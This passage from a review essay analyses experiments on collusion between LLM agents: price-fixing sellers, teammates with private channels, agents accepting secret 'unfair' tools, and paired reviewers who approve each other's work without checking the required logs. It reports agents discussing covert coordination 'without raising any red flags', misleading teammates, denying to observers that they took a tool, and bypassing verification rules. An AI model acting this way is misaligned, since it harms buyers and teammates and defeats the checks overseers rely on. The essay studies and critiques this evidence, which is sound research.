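| Gemini, Portuguese | $8.30, $8.30 | $4.95, $5.44 | $3,555, $3,560 | $2,704, $2,753 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | $7.01, $8.90 | $7.02, $7.21 | $4,413, $2,208 | $3,105, $3,093 |

Five of the six sellers had a lower median price with chat, and the sixth's was a cent higher. The Portuguese-speaking Gemini sellers' prices fell below the competitive price. All six earned less on average than the $3,200 they would have made by competing at a steady $6. Most charged a median of around $7, which should bring higher profits, but their prices varied so much that they lost the benefit.

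Neves and Bussmann interpret the results differently. They write that when the sellers could talk, Gemini achieved better prices and profits in Portuguese than in English, but their figures show the opposite. With chat, prices took about 150 rounds to settle above $6. They read this slowness as deliberate coordination, but sellers that were still working out the market would also be slow to settle. Because they chose representative runs instead of averaging over many, the fall in prices may be due to chance. Still, their figures don't support the idea that talk reliably raises prices.

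The two English-speaking Gemini sellers that chatted charged less than the English-speaking pair that did not, even though they discussed colluding. In round 17, one asked the other whether it had considered "price collusion to maximize our combined profits", and they agreed to raise prices by 5 to 10 cents in the next round. By round 119, one was assuring the other that "explicit collusion is off the table", while the other was looking for a way to coordinate "without raising any red flags". Someone reading only these messages would probably have concluded that the chat had raised prices.

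### From simulated sellers to real ones

The experiments may overstate how readily AI sellers would collude in real markets, because the chat channel is itself a hint to collude. Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to treat it as "an implicit nudge". They gave their sellers a channel shared only with competitors and prompted them to plan a message every round. Neves and Bussmann went further and encouraged their sellers to discuss anything that might increase profit. A model trained on text about cartels could easily infer that the experimenter wants to see collusion.

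Researchers could check this by giving sellers a channel they need for something else, such as arranging shared deliveries, and seeing whether they still discuss prices. They could also replace the messages with irrelevant text, as Lorè and colleagues did in their games. Neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Neves and Bussmann included such a control.

The prompts also make profit the main or only goal. In the sealed-bid study, the prompt described each agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and put wider concerns, such as risk checks, outside its job. An agent with those instructions has little reason to consider the buyers or the law. This makes its behavior less surprising, but the result still matters because a business could easily write a similar prompt without thinking about price fixing. A follow-up proposed in the study would test whether agents still collude when the prompt tells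 them to comply with antitrust law.

The known end date, by contrast, probably made price-fixing harder. Agrawal and colleagues told their agents in every round how many of the 30 rounds remained. In a market where undercutting pays, a known last round should unravel any price agreement, however patient the sellers are. Real sellers rarely know when they will last compete, so they may find an agreement easier to keep. A deadline also pushes sellers with unsold goods to accept low bids.

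Real markets are also more open than these simulations, where the same few sellers meet in every round, no new competitor can enter, and buyers can only keep bidding or go without. A real cartel that charges $96 for something that costs it $80 would attract other sellers, and its customers could look for substitutes.

The messages may matter legally even if they don't raise prices. Neves and Bussmann ask whether messages between pricing agents could count as a "concerted practice", meaning coordination that competition law can prohibit even without a formal agreement. Their example is a seller that told its rival in round 25 that it planned a very small price increase. If a company's agent writes this to a competitor's agent, the company may be held responsible even though no employee wrote or read the message.

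## Do agents working on a shared task collude against its purpose?

Teammates given a private channel tend to write messages that look more like collusion, but there is much less evidence that they act on those messages in ways that harm the team. The evidence of harmful action is stronger when the agents are rivals or when a rule keeps them from getting a reward. Unlike the AI sellers described above, teammates share an objective, so researchers can measure collusion by how much worse the team does.

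### Measuring collusion as a loss to the team

Nakamura and colleagues write a shared task as a sum of payoffs. Each agent controls some of the choices, each payoff depends on one or more of those choices, and the team tries to maximize the total. In one of their three settings, modelled on the project software Jira, each agent claims one ticket or none. The team gains points for every ticket claimed, with more for urgent ones, and loses points for the work required and for duplicate claims. Each agent knows only its own skills and spare hours, so the team has to talk. In one run, a one-hour review would have lost the team 1.12 points if an agent called Gillian did it and 1.75 if one called Stefania did, so Stefania suggested that Gillian take it. In the other two settings, agents schedule meetings or run hospital departments that share patients and supplies.

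Let *F* be the score the designer wants the team to maximise. If the team would normally reach plan *x*, but a coalition steers it to plan *y*, the loss is *F*(*x*) − *F*(*y*). In theory *x* is the best possible plan, but real agents rarely find it, so in practice *x* is the plan the same team reaches without collusion.

The coalition may care partly about the team's score and partly about a goal of its own, *C*. Nakamura and colleagues describe this mixture with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

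(1 − λ)*F* + λ*C*.

The weight λ sets how much the agents care about the coalition rather than the team, from 0 (only the team) to 1 (only the coalition). Suppose the cooperative plan scores 10 for the team and 0 for the coalition, while a rival plan scores 6 for the team and 8 for the coalition. The team loses 4 points if the agents choose the rival plan. The coalition values the cooperative plan at 10(1 − λ) and the rival plan at 6(1 − λ) + 8λ, or 6 + 2λ, so it prefers the rival plan once λ exceeds 1/3.

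In general, the switching point is the team's loss divided by the sum of the team's loss and the coalition's gain, here 4/(4 + 8), or 1/3. If the coalition gained only 2 from the rival plan, agents would switch only at a λ above 2/3. An agent with a λ of 0.4 would therefore betray the team in the first case but look loyal in the second, so good behavior on one task is weak evidence of good behavior on another where the coalition gains more from betrayal.

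λ describes agents that behave as if they were weighing the two goals, though no agent calculates it. Nakamura and colleagues distinguish the λ implied by an agent's instructions from the λ implied by its behavior. In unprompted collusion, the first is zero and the second is positive. In "collusion on paper", the agent's instructions favor the coalition but its behavior hardly does.

Two agents can lower a team's score by misjudging their skills as well as by colluding, so a lower score doesn't prove collusion. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compare the same team with and without a private channel, and add two other measures. To measure the coalition's advantage, they calculate how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice, then subtract the coalition's average from everyone else's. If coalition members each missed out on 1 point and the others on 3, the advantage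 is 2. For the second measure, GPT-5.4 reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

### A private channel between teammates

Nakamura and colleagues tested for unprompted collusion by giving two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the public one. They described the channel neutrally and left the task instructions unchanged. They ran each of 19 models on ten versions of the task, with and without the private channel, and compared the results.

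| Change when two agents get a private channel | Average across 19 models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's collusion score (0 to 5) | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Coalition's advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

The messages looked more collusive, but the pair didn't reliably gain anything. The abstract makes the stronger claim that most models show a propensity to collude. This appears to rest on the 11 of 19 models whose coalition advantage rose by any amount. If the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about one time in three. An appendix more cautiously describes unprompted collusion as occurring mainly in the messages.

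Even the rise in the judge's score may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In Nakamura and colleagues' example of an unprompted private message, an agent tells its partner which task it is claiming and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" The designer would want agents to divide the work this way, but not in messages the rest of the team can't read. On one of the judge's three scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a rise of half a point doesn't necessarily indicate collusion. The score rose by a full point or more for only two of the 19 models.

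Three human annotators rated 36 transcripts without knowing which condition each came from. The judge's ratings matched their consensus about as closely as an individual annotator's did. But the agreement was far from perfect, with rank correlations of 0.67, 0.37 and 0.42 on the three scales, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The strongest evidence that agents acted on unprompted collusion comes from GPT-4.1-mini. Nakamura and colleagues ran it on 50 versions of the task instead of ten, and the private channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, and they call the result exploratory. Two agents with a second channel can also exchange more information than the others, so the extra advantage may come from better planning rather than collusion. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that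 they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication. They could do so by giving the pair an extra channel that everyone else can read.

Larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones. Nearly all the teams were copies of a single model and made one round of decisions, so the experiments can't show whether a coalition would form over weeks of work or between models from different developers.

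### Agreeing to collude without doing it

In a second condition, Nakamura and colleagues told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and must maximise its joint reward. The coalition's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, which would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred. The judge's score also rose by at least a point in 15 models. But the models that talked most like colluders didn't gain more than the others (the correlation across models was −0.14, indistinguishable from zero).

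Some coalitions planned to collude but then failed to choose the tickets that would have benefited them. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether the other agents had taken the best tickets first by letting the colluders choose first in teams of Kimi-K2-Instruct agents. The colluders still didn't do significantly better, so better choices had been available. Similarly, two sellers in Neves and Bussmann's market discussed price collusion but still charged less than a pair that didn't communicate.

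One likely reason is that colluding well is difficult. In another experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave coalitions one of three ways to persuade teammates: presenting bad options as helpful advice, claiming authority, or offering favours. For example, one colluder publicly recommended an easy review task to a teammate, supposedly to spare it effort. The real aim was to keep a better ticket for the coalition. Claiming authority and offering favours sometimes backfired because both colluders went for the same ticket. In the worst cases, the coalition missed out on more than two and a half times as much as it did without persuasion.

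Nakamura and colleagues call helpful-sounding advice the most consistently effective tactic, but their table of averages doesn't clearly support this. It helped the coalition in five of the nine combinations of model and communication network, the same number as claiming authority, though it did less damage when it failed. Each average comes from only five runs, so the ranking could easily change.

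With Kimi agents, the plain instruction to maximise the coalition's reward increased the coalition's advantage more than prompts that told the agents to mislead their teammates.

A coalition's power depended largely on which agents were in it. In the hospital setting, one agent controlled the transfer of supplies between hospitals. Coalitions that included it usually achieved their goal, whether they were told to favour themselves quietly or to damage the whole system. Coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they could do little beyond scheduling their own patients. One well-placed agent with a partner may therefore pose a greater risk to a team than several agents with minor roles.

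### Accepting a tool labelled unfair

Nakamura and colleagues gave their agents a private channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents decide whether to take one. These agents were competitors rather than teammates, although one of the two games includes a resource that all players depend on.

In Liar's Bar, four players take turns placing cards face down and claiming that they match the round's target card. Only the next player may challenge. A player that is caught bluffing or challenges an honest play pulls the trigger of an imaginary revolver with one bullet in six chambers. In Cleanup, four players collect apples on a grid next to a river. Pollution builds up in the river and eventually stops the apples from growing. Each apple earns a point and cleaning earns nothing, so each player has an incentive to leave the cleaning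 to others. A player can also "zap" a neighbour, which freezes it for five steps.

Zeng and Rudzicz offered an agent either a private channel or a series of strategic hints, to share with one partner of its choice. The standard offer said outright that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed. A neutral version kept the tool private and exclusive but left out the words about unfairness and fighting the other players. The table shows how often models accepted:

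| Model | Channel, called unfair | Hints, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of the first twelve models | 100% | 98–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

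Most of the older models accepted the tool nearly every time, even when warned that it was unfair. The newer ones refused more often, but nearly all of their refusals disappeared when the warning was removed. Zeng and Rudzicz point out that someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to call the tool unfair, so the neutral offer is the more realistic test.

The agents didn't accept every tool that was described neutrally. Qwen2.5-72B always refused two harmless tools offered this way to all players, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused one and refused the other 63% of the time. One would also expect an agent that wants an advantage to refuse these tools, since a tool that everyone has doesn't provide one.

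Accepting the tool may not show a willingness to cheat, because the standard offer presented it as the game designer's choice, and a player could reasonably take it as part of a game about lying. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the reference to the designer, most models accepted as often as before, though GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%. Removing the instruction to win also changed how often some models accepted. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time but still always accepted the channel.

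The models seem to recognise the problem even when they accept. GPT-4.1 mentioned the unfair advantage in 90% of 40 explanations of why it accepted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in 87.5% of its refusals. GPT-4.1's explanations prioritised winning, while Claude's prioritised fairness.

One model's refusal can also block alliances that other models try to form. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of the hint offers it accepted. Claude always refused, so only 3% of the offers GPT-4.1 accepted led to an active alliance.

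Some agents later denied accepting the tool. Zeng and Rudzicz questioned the four newest models after they had accepted a neutral offer. In 72 of 456 cases the agent said it had not accepted the tool, nearly always when the prompt said the observer would see only its public report. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time under that condition, and Claude Opus 5 never did. But Sonnet 5 also often denied accepting tools that were fair and open to everyone, so its denials may not mean it was hiding something it considered wrong.

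### What the allies wrote, and who paid

For the full games, Zeng and Rudzicz used four small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Liar's Bar, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B accepted the private channel and sent each other 1,869 messages over 31 games. Zeng and Rudzicz searched these for set phrases and counted how many messages matched:

| Content | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Suggesting a strategy | 93.3% |
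| Affirming the alliance | 90.2% |
| Revealing the sender's own cards | 79.6% |
| Promising not to challenge the partner | 73.7% |
| Naming a player to eliminate | 73.6% |
| Mentioning secrecy | 45.3% |
| Planning a bluff | 12.3% |

These figures are rough because any message containing the words "my hand" counted as revealing cards, and the search for targets included the allies' own names. Some messages do name the wrong player, as when Luke wrote to his ally Mike, "let's take down Lily and Luke in Round 9". Zeng and Rudzicz say that no prompt asked for promises not to challenge, but one agent gave "our alliance rules" as its reason for such a promise, which suggests that the agents were at least partly echoing instructions.

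The allies acted on the promises. Their challenge rate fell from 97.6% before they had the channel to 30.7% afterwards. Unlike the Kimi coalitions, they had an agreement that was easy to carry out, since each only had to not challenge the other's plays.

Under the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, which Zeng and Rudzicz use, the alliances count as collusion only if every ally gained and every victim lost. These are the average points per player per game, before and after the private channel opened:

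| Game | Allies, before | Allies, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 10.3 | 31.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Cleanup | 6.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 0.3 |

Neither game clearly satisfies both conditions. In Liar's Bar, the allies' scores tripled, but the others did no worse than before. Zeng and Rudzicz count the others as victims because the same two players averaged 3.9 in the later games of runs without a tool. But in the runs with the channel, they were already at 3.0 before it opened, so the channel can't explain the gap. In Cleanup, the others lost almost everything, but the allies gained nothing. They averaged 5.9, about the same as their 6.0 in the later games without a tool.

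Cleanup is nevertheless the clearest case of an alliance damaging something everyone needed. The allies zapped as often as before, in about 65% of their moves. If they stopped zapping each other, all their attacks would hit the other two players, who would then spend much of the game frozen. Those two had done most of the cleaning before the alliance, but the share of their moves spent cleaning then fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the allies barely increased theirs. By the averages above, the four players' combined harvest fell from about 25 apples a game to about 12, while groups without a tool stayed at around 23 or 24. The allies' behavior resembles a feud over a shared resource more than a profitable conspiracy.

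### A rule that nobody can satisfy

In both of these studies, a coalition worked against other agents. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (September 2026), studied pairs of agents that had no rivals and could only work against the rules of their task. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, two agents each worked through a series of ten tasks, such as testing Python code, querying databases and extracting data. After each task, they discussed their work in a chat, and each gave a verdict on the other's result. They earned a shared bonus whenever a verdict was correct.

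The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after checking the complete raw log of what the partner had done. If the log was missing, the agent had to reject the work. But the researchers capped each message at 200 characters and each turn at 1,000, while the logs averaged 5,289 characters, so an agent could send less than a fifth of an average log in one turn.

The reward favored breaking the rule. The agents solved their tasks correctly 85% to 94% of the time. At 90%, an agent that accepts every unseen solution gives nine correct verdicts out of ten, while one that follows the rule and rejects them all gives one. The researchers defined collusion as both agents breaking the rule by accepting. Across ten models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, collusion occurred in 94% of the sequences and 66% of all rounds, and it became the norm in 79%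 of cases.

According to Rzeczpospolita, pairs of agents came to ignore the rule in three ways. Some negotiated openly, as Gemini-3.7-Flash did in 90% of trials, with the agents agreeing that since the full log wouldn't fit, both should accept and collect the points. In other pairs, one agent accepted without the log and earned the bonus, and its partner then lowered its own standard. This was typical of GPT-5.6-Luna (62.5%). In the third pattern, most common with Claude Opus 4.6 (68%), both agents separately concluded that they should ignore the rule, and neither proposed it.

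The last pattern may not be collusion. Rose and colleagues' definition can cover an agent that follows its partner's lead, but not two agents that independently find the same workaround. The 94% figure therefore combines explicit agreements, tacit agreements and parallel decisions that each agent might have made alone.

### Is it collusion or sensible adaptation?

The case for calling it collusion is that the rule was clear and the agents knew they were breaking it. Rzeczpospolita quotes the written reasoning of a Qwen-3.8-27B agent, which noted that the instructions required it to reject, decided that they were only a guideline, and accepted to maximise its gain. The rule's purpose was also obvious, since a developer who has agents check each other's work wants an approval to mean that somebody looked at the evidence. An agent that can't see the evidence should therefore withhold approval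 even if the work is probably fine, as an auditor would without receipts. If both agents approve everything, the check catches nothing, and 6% to 15% of the approved work is wrong.

On the other reading, the agents received contradictory instructions and picked the more sensible one. The rule required them to reject work that was usually good, while the bonus rewarded correct verdicts. People at work routinely ignore rules that can't be followed, and their managers often approve. This reading also fits the finding that collusion by Gemini-3.7-Flash fell from 72% to zero when the researchers gave agents points just for accepting, whether or not the work was correct. An agent that was only maximising points would have kept accepting. Rzeczpospolita takes the result to mean that the agents broke the rule only when they could rationalise it as serving accuracy, but accuracy could equally have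 been their actual reason. Both interpretations rest on a result for one model.

Under the measure from Nakamura and colleagues, the disagreement is about the designer's objective. If the objective is the number of correct verdicts, accepting everything raises the team's score from one in ten to nine in ten, so there is no loss and no collusion. If the objective is to keep bad work out, the answer depends on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose approving a sound result gains 1, approving a faulty one loses *c*, and rejecting scores 0. If nine in ten results are sound, accepting everything scores 9 − *c* for every ten results, which is worse than rejecting everything when *c* is above 9. A mistake in a summary of sales data probably does less harm than that, but one in code that controls payments could do far more.

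The agents couldn't settle this, because the experiment as Rzeczpospolita describes it offered only two verdicts. A careful employee would tell the manager that the log doesn't fit in the message. If agents could answer "cannot verify" without penalty and still accepted work unseen, they would be much harder to defend. The two readings also suggest different fixes. Sensible adaptation should stop once the designer raises the message limit so that agents can follow the rule, but a settled habit of approving each other's work might continue. Shared history does seem to matter, since erasing the agents' memory ended the practice altogether.

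## Is it the language that causes collusion, or the incentives?

Agents can collude without exchanging messages when their incentives favor it, so collusion does not always require language. Language could still contribute by letting an agent propose a plan the others would not have found, share information they can't get by watching, or persuade a reluctant partner. What agents write also stays in their memory, where it may guide later choices. Researchers can test these possibilities by removing the language and keeping the incentives, or the reverse.

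### High prices without a channel

The oldest evidence comes from programs that have no language. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple programs compete in a repeated Bertrand market, using Q-learning to estimate by trial and error how much profit each price would bring. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), the programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level. They also learned to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several rounds. But they needed long training, and Cahyono cites later work in which such collusion was fragile against a new rival.

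Fish and colleagues then put language models in the same market. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds and could not write to each other. Each saw both sellers' past prices, kept private notes and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. With a cost of $1, the competitive price was about $1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximised the sellers' joint profit, was about $1.93. GPT-4 agents settled above the competitive price, and the August 2026 version of the paper reports the same for GPT-5.2.

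Small differences in the prompt changed how high prices went. Some agents read that they should not "take actions which undermine profitability", while others read that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. A shop owner could write either sentence without thinking about collusion, but prices were clearly higher with the warning about profitability, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The hint about sales gave the agents no new information, since agents that hadn't read it said the same thing when asked.

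The agents' notes affected prices too, even though no other agent read them. Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the finished runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting. On average, the agent's next price was about 4 cents higher after the first and about 4 cents lower after the second. Both replacements also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

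Fish and colleagues think the agents kept prices high partly because they feared retaliation, and the agents did retaliate. But the retaliation looks too weak to explain the high prices. With the warning about profitability, an agent lowered its price by only about 1 cent on average after its rival cut by 10 cents. By the paper's demand formula, a seller that moves from $1.93 to $1.83 raises its profit by about 13%, and it would keep most of that gain if its rival responded so little. The average may hide stronger reactions to large cuts. If it doesn't, the agents were passing up profitable price cuts that their rivals would hardly have punished.

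Cahyono's pilot of the same market suggests that high opening prices could be another explanation. New GPT-6-Luna sellers opened near the price ceiling given in their prompts, which was above the monopoly price. In two of his five markets, prices stayed above the monopoly price. In the other three, replacing a seller raised prices instead of restoring competition. Two sellers that both start high can overcharge buyers without coordinating, so a high price without a message channel is not by itself evidence of tacit collusion.

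What the sellers can see also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller takes every buyer. Most of the standard learning programs they tested ended up charging close to cost. Language models could sustain higher prices when they set a new price every round and saw the full history of their rival's prices. Other language models saw a summary of their own profits and updated the probability of charging each price only every 25 or 50 rounds. When these models played each other, prices moved towards the competitive level.

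The two designs differ in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the rival's prices. But visible prices can partly replace messages, since a seller can hold a high price for its rival to see. Sellers can sometimes keep prices above cost without any stated agreement even when one can't see the other's price. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price while the other, which could not see it, learned from its own profits to charge slightly less. The first agent sometimes lowered its price briefly to win sales, then returned to the high one.

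Buyers can also lose when agents with different roles adapt to each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents.

### Plans that nobody has to propose

Sellers may not need a proposal if one arrangement is obvious to both. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) ran a Cournot market with two firms and two goods. Each firm could make one good for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its rival's costs were the reverse. The firms couldn't message each other and didn't know how many rounds they would play.

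In one GPT-4.1 run, each firm ended up selling only one good, and neither returned to a market it had left. The total value of what buyers bought, minus what they paid, fell to about 73% of its competitive level.

The payoffs make this arrangement easy to keep. The price of each good is 100 minus half the quantity sold. If both firms compete in both markets, each good sells for about $63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each sells only the good it makes cheaply, the price is $70 and each earns 1,800. A firm that re-enters its rival's market gains at most 200 for one round, then loses about 356 a round if competition returns permanently. Dividing the markets is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 0.36, compared with the 0.5 that two sellers need to sustain a common price in the simple Bertrand market.

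Not all of this specialisation hurts buyers, because it also shifts each good to the producer that can make it at lower cost. Lin and colleagues found that many of the six models they tested divided the markets, but only a few restricted output enough to harm buyers.

In game theory, a focal point is an option that stands out to everyone. Two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 to win a prize often choose 1, 50 or 100. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can use focal points to coordinate, with 28 questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. For example, if six of ten players choose one answer and four choose another, that chance is 42 in 90, or 47%.

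When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer more often depended on culture. Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to humans closed the gap. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose something arbitrary, such as the first item in a shuffled list.

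Groups of models from the same family matched much more often than mixed groups. In Lin and colleagues' study, both firms always used the same model, which may have made it easier for them to divide the markets without talking. A proposal in words should matter more when the models differ or when no option stands out, but Aharon and colleagues did not compare their silent players with players who could talk.

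One experiment used a game with some conflict of interest. Two players separately decide who should get each disk on a board. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Playing against recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B performed about as well as a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearest player. Distance serves the same purpose here as production cost does in Lin and colleagues' markets, though the agreement harms no third party.

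### Numbers in place of words

An experimenter can also limit agents to numbers, so that they can't make ordinary proposals or arguments but can still signal. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi and colleagues had agents send each other ten numbers with no assigned meaning before each choice. Other agents had to write random numbers with no instruction to communicate, or received numbers from a random generator.

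The numbers agents sent as messages were far from random. In one-round games, each model's five most common decimal numbers made up 65% to 100% of what it sent, and the most common were often payoffs from the game. In the Stag Hunt, for example, where a successful stag hunt pays 4, GPT-4o sent "4" most often. It's unclear what, if anything, the agents meant by these numbers.

The receivers' choices also varied with the numbers they got. Buscemi and colleagues tested this separately for each combination of model, game, personalities and number format. The link was statistically significant in 21 of 60 combinations when the sender's numbers were intended as messages, in 23 of 57 when the sender was only writing random numbers, and in none of 53 when the numbers came from the random generator. Receivers seem to react to numbers that a model produces, whether or not those numbers are intended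 as messages.

Receiving meaningless numbers sometimes changed how much agents cooperated. Pairs of Mistral Large agents with cooperative personalities usually cooperated in at least 85% of their Prisoner's Dilemma choices, but in only about 60% after receiving randomly generated numbers. Messages can therefore affect behavior even when they carry no information.

Words didn't reliably produce more cooperation than numbers. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated in 53% of their choices when they exchanged decimal numbers, but in only 2% when they wrote in English. Selfish GPT-4o pairs cooperated more in English than with numbers.

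In an earlier version of the study, published in January 2026, Buscemi and colleagues tested only GPT-4o. They tracked how cooperation changed over ten rounds and found a correlation of 0.49 between decimal numbers and English, but the correlation between silence and English was almost as high, at 0.44. They conclude that much of the behavior comes from the game's structure and incentives rather than communication. The later version reuses most of the GPT-4o results, so it adds evidence about other models but is not an independent check on the GPT-4o results. Neither version tests collusion directly, because the games have no outsider to harm.

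### Removing the reward but keeping the words

*Sticky Collusion*, published in October 2026, tests the reverse case. Cahyono used the game in which two agents check each other's work. The agents should reject work when they can't see the complete log, but the reward favors accepting it.

Each episode is one round of tasks, messages and verdicts. Pairs of agents played until both had accepted each other's work in two episodes. Their memories were then saved, and play resumed from that point under different conditions. Three models supplied 15 of these histories each, and the experiments had 1,325 runs in total. Another 45 pairs could talk but never had a reward. They never colluded in 450 episodes, so being able to talk was not enough on its own to start collusion.

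Once it had started, however, it often continued without the reward. The table shows how often both agents accepted each other's work after each change:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
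| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| No reward, no memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No reward, no past chat | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| No reward, no private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| No reward, no recorded reasons for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |

Telling GPT-6-Luna that rewards had ended lowered its rate, but not consistently across histories. Its prompt still included an instruction to maximise its reward, so Cahyono removed that instruction in a further test, and the rate stayed at 59%. One Gemini agent wrote that it was "torn" without rewards, and then accepted.

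The penalty of 10 points each time an agent accepted work without the complete log had no significant effect on its own. When a message also named the violation, collusion fell in all 15 of GPT-6-Luna's histories. The penalty was the same size in both cases, so the message reduced this model's collusion more than the lost points did. The message had much less effect on the other two models.

Cahyono tested whether the agents were only repeating their last answer. The test took histories from before collusion began, in which agents had mostly rejected, and changed the rule so that a summary was enough. Of the first 90 verdicts, 88 were acceptances, so agents with a record of rejecting could switch at once. The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek, whose agents had rejected only about twice on average before they began to collude.

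### Can a colluder persuade a newcomer?

Cahyono tested this by erasing one agent's memory, which in effect paired a new agent with an experienced colluder. With the reward off, the colluder still accepted 73% of its partner's work for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. The new agent never accepted any of the colluder's work, although the two exchanged messages in every episode. For GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, the new agent seemed to influence the colluder instead, since the colluder accepted less often than it had with its old partner.

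This is good evidence that ordinary conversation doesn't pass the habit on, but it's a limited test of persuasion. Messages could have only 200 characters, nobody asked the colluder to persuade its partner, and it didn't know that its partner was new. When Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna colluders about the replacement, they behaved the same, and none mentioned it in their messages in the next episode. A colluder that was trying to recruit its partner might succeed more often.

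With the reward on, collusion often returned. GPT-6-Luna pairs reached two joint acceptances within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run, even when both agents were new. Collusion also re-formed in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model family.

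The experienced colluder made collusion return sooner, but perhaps not through what it said. It was already accepting its partner's work, so the pair colluded as soon as the newcomer started accepting too. An agent also earns points when its partner correctly accepts its work, so the newcomer could see acceptance being rewarded. When both agents were the same model, only Gemini newcomers clearly accepted more often with a colluder than with another new agent.

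### What the memory holds

Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every history. When Cahyono removed only part of the memory, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding if it lost the past chat, while DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part it lost. A developer therefore can't assume that deleting messages will end established collusion.

Gemini's results also depended on how collusion had begun. After Cahyono deleted the chat, the rate fell to 22% in the ten histories without an explicit agreement, but was still 96% in the five where collusion had started with one in the chat. Cahyono suggests that these agents had repeated their agreement elsewhere, for example in the reasons for their verdicts. The samples are small, but the results fit Fonseca and Normann's finding that students kept prices high after their chat closed.

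Agents in this game usually did not need to propose a plan to collude. Of the 45 pairs, 36 began colluding without an explicit agreement. Explicit agreements started the collusion in four DeepSeek histories, five Gemini histories and none of GPT-6-Luna's.

A smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that, for this model at least, remembering past talk and collusion was not enough to keep agents colluding unless they also remembered the period when collusion was rewarded. After the reward stopped, agents that could remember only their last two episodes stopped colluding immediately. Among agents that could remember the last five, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Agents with the full history still colluded 72% of the time in the sixth to tenth episodes after the reward stopped.

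Collusion also nearly disappeared when agents could follow the rule. Cahyono lifted the message limit, told the agents that complete logs now fit, and planted faults in one agent's work. The experienced colluders accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they had not developed a general habit of approving whatever their partner did. In further tests with ten GPT-6-Luna histories, none of the colluders lied to an auditor to protect its partner, and they rarely accepted work that the partner had admitted might be wrong.

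### When words are needed

In another GPT-6-Luna test, Cahyono closed the channel completely but kept the reward, and the colluders accepted only 4 of 60 pieces of work. In a comparable test where they could read summaries, they accepted 50 of 60. So the messages mattered as evidence about the work, even though few pairs had used them to make an agreement. Collusion here required both the incentive and the channel, since pairs with a channel but no reward didn't collude either.

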